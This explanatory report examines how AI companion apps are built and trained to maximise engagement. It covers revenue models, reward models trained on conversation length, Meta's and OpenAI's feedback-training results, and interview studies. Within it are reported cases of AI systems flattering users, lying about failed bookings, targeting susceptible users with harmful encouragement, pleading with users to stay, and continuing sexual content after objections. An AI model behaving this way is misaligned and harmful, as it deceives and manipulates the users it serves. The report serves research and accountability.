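# How AI Companion Apps Are Designed to Maximise Engagement

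## Companion apps, their revenue and the three-part pattern

An AI companion app mainly offers a continuing simulated relationship with an AI character, such as a friend or romantic partner. The user types or speaks, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies) generates the character's side of the conversation. The app stores details, such as last week's quarrel or the name of the user's sister, so that the character can refer to them later. Replika, launched in 2017, offers one companion whose looks and personality the user can shape. Character.AI and Talkie offer large catalogues of characters, many made by other users.

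Memory is a large part of what separates companion apps from ordinary chatbots. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) distinguish tools and services from companion systems, which aim to form a bond with a particular user by building up a shared history. Tools can also remember their users, but companion systems depend on that memory. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) used app-store listings to identify companion apps. They counted an app if it advertised a persistent character with a recognisable identity, let users converse freely rather than choose from fixed replies, and generated its answers with an AI model. ChatGPT and Claude did not qualify because they had no such character. Grok qualified on the iPhone, where it had a "companions" feature, but not on Android.

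Many people also seek company from general assistants. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), published by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", with the same risks in any sufficiently capable chatbot. That account fits users but is less useful for understanding companies' incentives. A firm that sells a general assistant also earns money from people who want a spreadsheet fixed, whereas *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) points out that the companies behind romantic companions profit when users invest in the relationship itself.

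Surveys tend to group companion apps with general-purpose chatbots, so the following two figures do not measure the audience for companion apps alone. Shimabukuro (2026) reported an Elon University finding that 27% of American adult internet users have social or emotional relationships with AI, a figure that includes users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, found in spring 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. Its definition also covered ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).

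### Size of the market

The number of apps has grown quickly, though how quickly depends on what one counts. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) repeats a press count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Brigham and her co-authors searched Apple's and Google's stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". They classified 881 listings and, after removing duplicates, counted 489 apps. Their search tool returned at most 249 results per term, and they left out companions that exist only on the web, so the true total was probably higher.

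Deepsee.io, a firm that vets advertising space, found far more apps. In July 2026 it listed 4,346 character and companion apps, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land. That total counts 306 apps twice because they are on both stores, so there are about 4,040 separate products. Deepsee.io counted more broadly than the academic researchers did, and it has a commercial interest in the category because it warns advertisers about it. The difference between 489 and 4,346 is therefore weak evidence of growth.

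Most of these apps have few users. In Deepsee.io's list, the ten largest on Google Play account for about 44% of all downloads, while 86% of the listings have 100,000 downloads or fewer. Design decisions at a handful of companies therefore affect a large share of users. Many of the other apps are very small operations. One developer interviewed for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) built his platform, Seewa AI, alone in three weeks. The same article cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate that the British companion sector earned about £1.3bn in 2024, with growth of 32% a year projected for the following four years. At that rate, it would earn about £3.9bn in 2028.

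### How revenue depends on use

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, purchases of in-app tokens and online marketing, often at once. Each ties revenue to use in a different way. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and its sister app Xingye, lists all three among the sources of income for its consumer products.

A subscriber pays the same amount however much they chat, but the company pays for the computing behind each reply. If the monthly price is p, each reply costs c and the subscriber receives m replies, the company keeps p − cm that month. It therefore earns the most in any single month from a subscriber who never chats, but silent subscribers may cancel. If a fraction d of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts 1/d months and is worth (p − cm)/d. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, records a Replika price of $19.99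 a month. At that price, a subscriber brings in about $200 before costs if 10% cancel each month, and about $400 if 5% do (both rates are hypothetical). More conversation is profitable if it keeps subscribers long enough for the added revenue to exceed the cost of the extra replies.

Replika also sells lifetime access for $299.99, the price of about 15 monthly payments. After that purchase, each further conversation costs the company money and brings in no more subscription income, although the user may still buy other things. A company that relied entirely on lifetime sales would have reason to make the companion less engaging once the user had paid.

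Well under 5% of users take out a companion subscription, according to PPC Land. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," its developer, Noé Campo, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Campo needs free users to want to keep talking when their messages run out. HereHaven, a rival, gives free users unlimited messages and sells subscriptions that add longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with one character.

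Advertising revenue has no such ceiling, because each session offers new chances to show an advertisement. The company gains from every session as long as the advertisements earn more than the replies cost. Rauh and colleagues audited five apps and found that HiWaifu plays a full-screen video each time a user opens a chat. Other firms now place advertisements inside companion conversations and match them to the topic, so they benefit from what users disclose as well as from the time they spend.

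In-app currency falls between the two. Users buy coins or gems and spend them on images, clothes for the companion or further chat. Someone who talks all day but buys nothing brings in no revenue directly. Developers can link use more closely to revenue by giving users currency. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, six gave currency for watching advertisements and three gave it for time spent in the app. A balance too small to buy anything also gives users a reason to return and add to it.

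Minh Luong, who built and later sold the platform OpenCharacter, said the industry's aim was to "just maximise engagement". This is almost literally true of companies funded by advertising. A company funded by subscriptions wants users to become attached enough to keep paying. Long conversations help build that attachment, but they also cost the company money.

### Engagement measures and dark patterns

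Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days on which the user came back. Developers track several measures of it, and one can rise while another falls. Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per session. Retention is the share of new users still active a given number of days after their first conversation, and day 30 is a common target. If 1,000 people start on 1 March and 200 of them are still active 30 days later, day-30 retention is 20%. Someone who sends 300 messages in one night and then deletes the app raises mean conversation length but lowers retention. Churn is the loss of users who stop using or paying for a product. A subscriber who no longer uses the app but has forgotten about the monthly charge counts as churned only if the developer measures activity rather than payment.

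Averages also hide differences among users. Luong told the Bureau that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. If the 30 minutes is a mean, that 1% accounted for about 6 to 8% of all time spent. A change that made only the heaviest users stay longer would raise the company's average slightly, as if all users were staying a little longer.

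Companion apps keep fewer of their new users in the early period than dating apps do, according to DatingNews's account of research by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. High engagement therefore doesn't prove that companion apps are unusually good at keeping users.

None of these measures shows whether the user benefited from the time spent. A dark pattern is an interface that alters choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended this. Rauh and her co-authors take this definition from earlier work by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer. A familiar example is a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. A relationship-based deceptive pattern is a dark pattern that exploits the impulse to form and look after relationships. The term comes from *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues. Campo's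 automated emails are a good example. When a Seewa user has been silent for several days, the system sends a message drawn from their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The email plays on the feeling that somebody is waiting, rather than the fear of losing a bargain that a shopping site's countdown timer exploits.

Affection alone does not meet either definition. Both require that the user end up worse off, perhaps by losing money or sleep or neglecting friends, and a lonely person who welcomes the email and enjoys the chat that follows may not be worse off at all. Anyone who applies the label to a whole product has to show that it leaves users worse off, and a high retention figure is not enough evidence of that.

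### The three-part pattern

Critics of companion apps often describe a three-part pattern in which the companion always moves the relationship towards greater intimacy, it never resists the user, and the app rewards time spent alone with it. Resistance here means anything that slows or opposes the user, such as disagreement, refusal, a pause or an ending. The pattern is a hypothesis about many products, and an outsider could look for signs of each part.

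| Part of the pattern | A sign of it | A sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| The companion always advances intimacy | It professes attachment in the first few conversations to a user who has shown no romantic interest | It remains a friend for weeks to a user who wants a friend |
| The companion never resists | It drops a correct objection as soon as the user shows displeasure | It maintains a disagreement or refuses a request when giving way would please the user |
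| The app rewards time alone | A relationship level (a displayed score of closeness) rises with use and unlocks features | Extra hours bring no reward, or the app encourages time with other people |

If "always" and "never" are meant literally, a single counterexample disproves the description, and counterexamples exist. Hiniker and colleagues report companions that accuse their users of not "really" loving them or of being secretly interested in someone else. One user complained that such arguments quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. A companion that picks a fight is resisting the user, which contradicts the pattern as stated. But the quarrel still fits the commercial explanation of the pattern, since it prolongs the conversation and may sell a subscription. Stronger evidence against that explanation would be friction that reduces use, such as a companion that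 ends a long conversation at two in the morning and does not offer to resume it for a fee.

Not every app rewards time alone with a companion, either. Brigham and her colleagues found some form of levels in 12 of their 30 apps, and five apps let users communicate directly with one another. The three-part pattern is more useful as a claim that most companions lean the same way and that the exceptions seldom reduce use. Testing that claim takes many conversations with each app, because a language model can give different answers to the same message, and a single declaration of love doesn't show how often a companion makes them.

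Even a consistent result would not show how the behaviour came about. A developer may have written it into the model's standing instructions, which users usually do not see. A line telling a character to be devoted and never to say goodbye could produce much of the pattern. The behaviour could also come from training. Leibo and colleagues treat a system's persona as a design choice that developers put in place through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards replies that people rate highly. If people rate warm agreement highly, the model can become warmer and more agreeable without being instructed to.

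Product tests can have the same result. A company shows two versions of a companion to two random groups of users and keeps the version with the higher day-30 retention. That may be the clingier one, even if the staff looked only at retention and never discussed clinginess. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies companion apps, told the Bureau that users provide signals about what keeps them interested and that an app can adapt to whatever works best.

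Many apps also offer characters written by users rather than the company. Sixteen of the 30 apps in Brigham's sample let users create companions and share them publicly. Of the five apps that Rauh and her co-authors audited, the three with such marketplaces display usage figures and pay in-app currency to the creators of popular characters. An amateur may have written the jealous boyfriend at the top of the list, and other users' clicks put him there. The company still chose to display and reward popularity, which is different from asking for jealous characters.

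The pattern therefore does not prove intent, and a design can be a dark pattern without intent. Campo's emails are a rare case of a developer openly describing the purpose. For most apps, establishing intent would require the internal instructions, the training objective or the criteria staff used to choose between versions.

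## How training for longer conversations shapes a companion

Some developers have published the measures they use to train and test companions. The most detailed accounts come from Microsoft, Meta and a smaller company, Chai Research. These accounts show how a target such as longer conversations can change what a companion says, even if no one at the company asks for that change.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

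Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion that would form lasting emotional ties with its users. A friendly chat has no clear finishing point, as booking a ticket does, so the developers needed another measure of success. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) chose conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns in one sitting, and tracked it alongside the number of active users. They reported an average of 23, which they said was higher than for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans.

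The team treated a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, XiaoIce selected a skill, such as general chat or recommending music, and then a reply, to maximise the expected number of turns. The researchers knew that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, but that few people return to a chatbot that keeps saying it. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months. They also kept skills that shortened conversations by finishing a task quickly, because they expected useful skills to strengthen the bond over time.

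Averaging over a long period does not show whether people talk a lot because they enjoy it or because they have nobody else. Shum, He and Li's *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier Microsoft paper, cites long sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value to users. The longest lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. By the time of the later paper, the developers had imposed a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect users' health. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning. Zhou and colleagues worried that users might cut themselves off from other people, or become addicted to a personality too perfect for any human to match. Microsoft had to add these limits by hand because its main measure of success did not reward them.

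### Chai's method

Chai Research runs an app on which users talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company trained its chatbots directly for longer conversations. Chai ultimately wanted higher day-30 retention, but a retention test takes a month, and each group of users has to stay on the same model throughout. A test of conversation length could finish in twelve hours.

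Suppose a conversation C contains n user messages, each followed by a reply. Over a set D of conversations, the mean conversation length is:

MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|, where |C| = n

To improve this figure, Chai needed to know which replies kept people talking. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the company took its labels from what users did next. It chose a number K and labelled the i-th reply as follows:

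yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ n − K
yᵢ = 0 if i > n − K

A reply therefore counts as a success only if the user sent at least K more messages after it. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the text makes clear that the last K replies are the failures.)

Chai then trained a reward model, which is a model that scores replies, here by how likely they are to keep the user engaged. It used versions of GPT-2, a small language model, and drew on a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. For each reply rᵢ, the reward model estimates the probability of a successful label, given the conversation so far:

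R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, earlier messages and replies)

The last step is best-of-N selection. Each time the user sends a message, the chat model writes N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the app shows the one with the highest score:

reply shown = argmax R(r), over the candidates r¹, r², …, rᴺ

Chai usually chose each reply from four candidates. The chat model did not change, so the pressure towards longer conversations came entirely from this choice. Using sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but quadrupled the cost of generating each reply. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

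Suppose a conversation has six replies and K = 2. Chai's method labels the first four replies as successes and the last two as failures. If the user arrives upset about a row with her sister, the fifth reply might suggest phoning the sister, the user might write that she will do it now, and the sixth reply might wish her luck. She leaves happy, but both replies count as failures because she sent only one message after the fifth and none after the sixth. If the fifth reply had asked what else her sister had done wrong, and the user had complained for ten more messages, it would have counted as a success. The method therefore penalises replies that let the user leave contentedly. This is an inference from the method, since Irvine and his co-authors report how long people talked and whether they came back, not what the selected replies said.

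A reply is labelled successful if the user sends at least K more messages, so the last K replies in every conversation are labelled failures, even when the user leaves because dinner is ready. A reward model can still learn from how the labels differ between replies to similar messages. When a user says it is time for bed, most replies get no answer. When K is two, the few that draw out two more messages are labelled successful, and they probably include many questions, cliffhangers and pleas to stay. With enough examples, the model could learn to score such replies above a simple "good night".

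Selection can then make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that one in twenty of the chat model's candidate replies to a goodbye is a plea to stay, and that the reward model always scores pleas highest. The app will show a plea whenever at least one candidate is a plea, which happens about 19% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 56% of the time with sixteen. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a company could end up with the pleas that some companions make to departing users without writing them into any instructions. Best-of-N selection can only produce this result if the chat model already writes some pleas.

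### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its method on live users, giving some the ordinary chat model and others the same model with a reward model choosing the replies. The company reports that the method increased mean conversation length by up to 70%. In one test, a reward model trained on 12 million examples raised the mean by 50.9%.

Those averages exclude conversations of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500, and a few very long conversations would have made the average unstable. The cut-off makes the statistics more reliable, but it removes the sessions in which overuse is most likely. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results. In addition, the company was testing its own product.

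Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing three ways of labelling replies. The continuation label is the one described above. The no-retry label counts a reply as a success unless the user pressed a button to request a different one. The combined label counts a reply as a success only if the user continued and did not request a different one. All results are relative to a group with no reward model.

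| Label | Mean conversation length | Share of replies retried | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Combined | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper does not give the underlying retention rates. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the continuation label would have raised that to 11.2%, the no-retry label to 12.5% and the combined label to 13%.

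The continuation label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen it and lost users it could have kept. The published margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points either way. If those are standard errors, the difference between the continuation and no-retry labels is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. The difference between the no-retry and combined labels could easily be due to chance.

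One possible explanation for the difference in retention is that, under the no-retry label, a kind goodbye counts as a success if the user accepts it. Under the continuation label, any reply that provokes an answer counts as a success, including a quarrelsome or confusing one that the user remembers with annoyance the next day. But the continuation label reduced retries by as much as the no-retry label did, so the difference cannot simply be that users of the no-retry version saw fewer replies they wanted to replace. The paper does not explain the difference.

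Users' explicit ratings were a weaker guide to conversation length. Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. One trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

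Other kinds of consumer service have a similar problem with easily counted activity. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behaviour that predicts when an occasional user of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, will become a regular one. Clicks and light browsing across many subjects seemed to be good signs, but became bad ones once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth remained good signs. These are correlations on a site that recommends pictures, so they are weak evidence about companions, but they make Chai's result less surprising.

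Retention is still a measure of use, though, and people also return to things they would rather give up.

### Signals that reward an ending

Training on a different signal can make a model more likely to end conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant on "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. A reward model estimated the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Unlike Chai, Meta then trained the assistant itself to produce high-scoring replies, while also training it for helpfulness and safety.

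In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that put no weight on them. Among the most common uses, the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant became more cheerful, but it also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. In some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one.

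Chai's continuation label counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, while Meta's hearts tend to appear on the last reply. Meta's results are therefore good evidence that a training signal that happens to correlate with the end of a conversation can change how a model handles endings. They make the inference about Chai's method more plausible, but they do not show that Chai's characters discouraged users from leaving.

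Meta has also trained characters explicitly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is based on how often users were active during the test week, and depth on how much active users did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each test lasted seven days, so none measured day-30 retention.

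The main training signal came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also trained a model to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Meta used these predictions to help select training examples, but decided that such signals were too easy to exploit as direct rewards. Thumbs-up reactions had a similar flaw to hearts. They clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common, so they favoured flattering replies.

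Version 12 showed that optimising a score too far can reduce engagement. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, when 50% to 65% was normal, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65%. Even a company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to limit its training on imperfect signals, although that limit does not necessarily protect users.

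Across the fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and refusals of harmless requests in user conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. At least some of the reduction in friction was intentional rather than an unplanned effect of engagement training, because Meta had asked its annotators to mark needless refusals and was trying to reduce preaching.

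Academic researchers have begun to train models on what happens later in a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a method that plays out possible continuations with a simulated user and rewards replies according to that user's eventual reaction. The paper tests the method on emotional support and on persuading people to support good causes. A companion trained this way could learn to make remarks that keep the user engaged several messages later, which would be harder to spot than a plea to stay when the user tries to leave.

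### Different behaviour for susceptible users

All the live tests above report averages, and a model can raise an average by treating some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave approving or disapproving feedback. The researchers retrained the model on that feedback and repeated the process several times.

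The experiments covered four settings, in which users confided in a therapist-like chatbot, tried to book something through a system whose failures they couldn't see, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use to users who wanted to hear it. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad feedback.

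In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Targeting earns more approval because a model that encourages nobody pleases 98 users in 100, while one that can tell the users apart can please all 100. The background information hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the researchers left out such hints and the two groups differed in other ways.

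The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up up to 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk customers out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

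This is a serious problem for anyone who audits a companion app by posing as a typical user, because they might see only good behaviour. A companion that remembers months of personal conversations also has far more information about a user's weaknesses than the short descriptions in the experiment provided.

The experiment nevertheless shows only what can happen, not how often. No real people took part, the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the training rewarded approval rather than time spent. Williams and colleagues described one of their four settings as unrealistic. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

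### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related failure with real users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It supported their doubts and anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

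According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response.

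OpenAI had not asked for a model that flattered users, and its published guidelines prohibited flattery. The behaviour emerged in training and then passed a product test because the test measured whether people liked the model. The case shows how a company can produce a behaviour that nobody specified. It does not show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The case may also not apply directly to companion apps, since ChatGPT is a general assistant and a thumbs-up is a different signal from a longer conversation.

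OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Chai's 30-day test supports the idea that a longer period can change which version looks best. Whether that version is better for the user depends on what the company measures at the end of the period.

### What companion companies disclose

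MiniMax, the company behind Talkie and Xingye, now says openly that it trains on user behaviour. Its technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training role-play with "implicit and explicit feedback from real product interactions". The company filters this feedback to remove misleading patterns, but in describing this process it does not say which user actions count as feedback or whether they include time spent.

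The same report describes an automated test that marks models down for mistakes such as breaking character or contradicting the story. Scores on this test closely track engagement in the live product. MiniMax can therefore pick models that are likely to hold users' attention without testing for engagement directly. This may be harmless, as people prefer a story that makes sense.

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that users of Talkie and Xingye tend to press "regenerate" at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, because they want to create their own "perfect moment". This complicates Chai's no-retry label, since a retry can be a sign of deep involvement as well as irritation. A model trained to avoid retries might learn to produce the desired confession on the first attempt.

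Much less is public about the best-known Western apps. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Chai's paper is therefore still unusually informative, although its chat model was GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is very weak by current standards. Labelling and best-of-N selection work the same way with a stronger model, but the candidate replies would be more persuasive.

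### Other causes of the same behaviour

A companion can be intimate and clinging without any engagement training, possibly because of the text it learned from. Chai trained its chat model on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data produced bland replies. Characters in fiction, especially romantic fiction, declare their love and beg each other not to leave, so a model trained on fiction may do the same.

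Chai's tests show that this choice of text matters. The company compared its chat model with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J with different additional training. Without a reward model, conversations with Pygmalion were 16.4% longer than those with Chai's model. Adding a reward model to Chai's model lengthened conversations by 36.9%, and switching to Pygmalion as well raised the increase to 54.3%. The reward model had the larger effect in this test, and the two effects roughly added up.

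Developers can also give a companion the manner of another company's model by training it on that model's conversations. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained on conversations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played characters and another model played users with ten different styles. A companion built this way could pick up Claude's warmth, or its willingness to disagree, even if its developers used no data about what keeps people talking.

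Written personas shape a companion more directly. Microsoft studied the conversations of millions of people and found that most of those who avoided swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests were young women. It then gave XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. xAI instructed Ani, the companion in Grok, to be devoted. Such instructions have more effect as models get better at following them. At Meta, the share of test replies that violated a character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

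Many users also want romance and ask for it, and language models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far. Meta found this when it tried to reduce its characters' use of emojis. It hid emojis from the reward model so they could not affect the scores, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The researchers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages. A user's affectionate messages may make the model's replies more affectionate in the same way.

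Popularity rankings can steer newcomers towards possessive characters even if the underlying model never changes. Rankings can also affect later training, because popular characters generate more conversations to train on. Partly for this reason, Meta limited each character to 3% of its training conversations.

Experiments could separate these causes. A company could isolate the effect of the training signal by keeping the chat model and persona fixed, assigning users at random to different reward models, and counting how often each version pleads, declares love or accepts a goodbye. Chai ran most of this experiment but reported only the effects on use. It also published models and the conversation data, which outsiders could use to compare how a warm goodbye and a plea to stay score as replies to the same message.

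To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers could test a model before it has had any engagement training. If it already pleads as often as the finished companion, the text is probably responsible. To test the effect of a written persona, they could give the same model a plain description, such as a friendly colleague, and see whether the behaviour disappears. They could use scripted users who want only friendship to measure how much of the romance depends on user demand. To test the effect of rankings, they could compare an app's most popular characters with a random selection that runs on the same model.

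More than one cause may be necessary. For example, a model can pick up the occasional plea from fiction, and a reward model can then make pleas much more common. Outsiders can test the effects of personas, demand and rankings on a live app, at least if it lets them create characters. But for most apps, only the company can compare the model before and after engagement training.

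## How companions escalate intimacy

A companion can deepen a simulated relationship by professing attachment early, asking questions that lead the user to confide in it, and then trying to turn the friendship into a romance. It may then offer sexual scenes and exclusive extras, which some apps sell and others unlock at higher relationship levels. Few relationships follow this order exactly, and some companions begin as lovers. If a user asks for a girlfriend and the app supplies one, the user has set the level of intimacy. Critics object to companions that go further than the user has, so the evidence has to show whether the user or the companion escalated first.

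### Interviews with people who dated an AI

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries for a study published in September 2026. All of them had had a romantic relationship with an AI system when they were about 18 to 25. The researchers found participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted publicly about their AI partners. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average and covered how each relationship had developed, including its conflicts and its closest moments.

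Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Each had a week to add screenshots to an online board with 13 prompts, including one for a bedtime conversation. The excerpts show what the companion wrote, so they are better evidence than a user's memory, but participants chose which ones to share.

Chen and Hiniker sorted the material into three themes. "Manufacturing intimacy" covers companions' attempts to escalate the relationship, close agreement with the user, and claims to be real. "Fostering co-dependency" covers companions that said they needed the user, promised to always be there and kept asking for more conversation. "Violating relational boundaries" covers possessiveness, unwanted sexual content and manufactured arguments. The researchers did not count how often each behaviour occurred. There were only 16 volunteers, a few of whom had already posted about their relationships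 online, so a count would be weak evidence about users in general.

The participants had also used different kinds of product. Ten had used companion apps or character platforms, such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid. Five had used only general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek). The remaining participant had used Grok, a general assistant with companions built in.

### From confidences to proposals

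A declaration of attachment can change how a user sees the software. One Replika user told her companion she was afraid of being single at college and dying alone with her cats. It assured her she would meet plenty of people and added, "you have me". She told Chen and Hiniker that, after that, it seemed more like a person than a tool. A DeepSeek user's companion went further, telling her that its existence was "simply the truth". Published accounts rarely date such declarations, so they do not show whether the companion or the user professed attachment first.

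Companions often asked about the user's feelings. The Grok user told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it and said he felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the better feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that xAI instructed at least one Grok character, a conspiracy theorist, to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions.

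Companions also confide in users. When an autistic Kindroid user complained that his family did not understand him, his companion replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. He felt that they could relate to each other, and considered the $40 he paid worth it. According to psychologists' social penetration theory, which Chen and Hiniker cite, people grow close by noticing changes in each other's intimacy and adjusting their own. A companion risks nothing by starting this process with an invented childhood, but the user gives away real information, which the app can bring up later. One participant's companion mentioned small details she had told it days earlier, and she took this as a sign that it cared.

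Chen and Hiniker describe three cases in which the companion moved towards romance before the user did:

- A woman who used Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the assistant asked whether she would be willing. She agreed, and the romance began.
- A Character.AI companion took its user to a playground in their shared story, called her the most important person in its life and said it wanted to spend the rest of its time with her. She understood this as a kind of proposal.
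- A ChatGPT user's companion flirted with him before they were a couple. He set up a scene in which they slept in separate rooms, and the companion wrote itself into his bed.

These cases show that a model can start a romance without an explicit request. They are much weaker evidence that companion companies design their products to do so. Two of the three involved general assistants, and the third involved a user-made Character.AI character taken from a book. Romantic fiction in the training data, or affectionate messages earlier in the chat, could explain all three. Short excerpts cannot rule out earlier affectionate messages, because they leave out most of what the user wrote beforehand.

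The evidence on unwanted sexual content is stronger, because two users objected and their companions carried on. One, who used Maoxiang, said her companion turned every topic into sex and would not teach her anything until it had indulged its fantasies. When she told it she disliked this, they argued, and it said that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. The other, a Character.AI user, was describing a dinner when her companion said she looked "delicious" and that it couldn't control itself. When she told it to stop, it apologised and then did it again.

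Another participant sought out sexual content. He had used Replika and Nomi, and was drawn to Kindroid because, unlike them, it could make explicit images. An app that charges for such images can profit from users like him without pushing the images on anyone else.

### Ani's instructions

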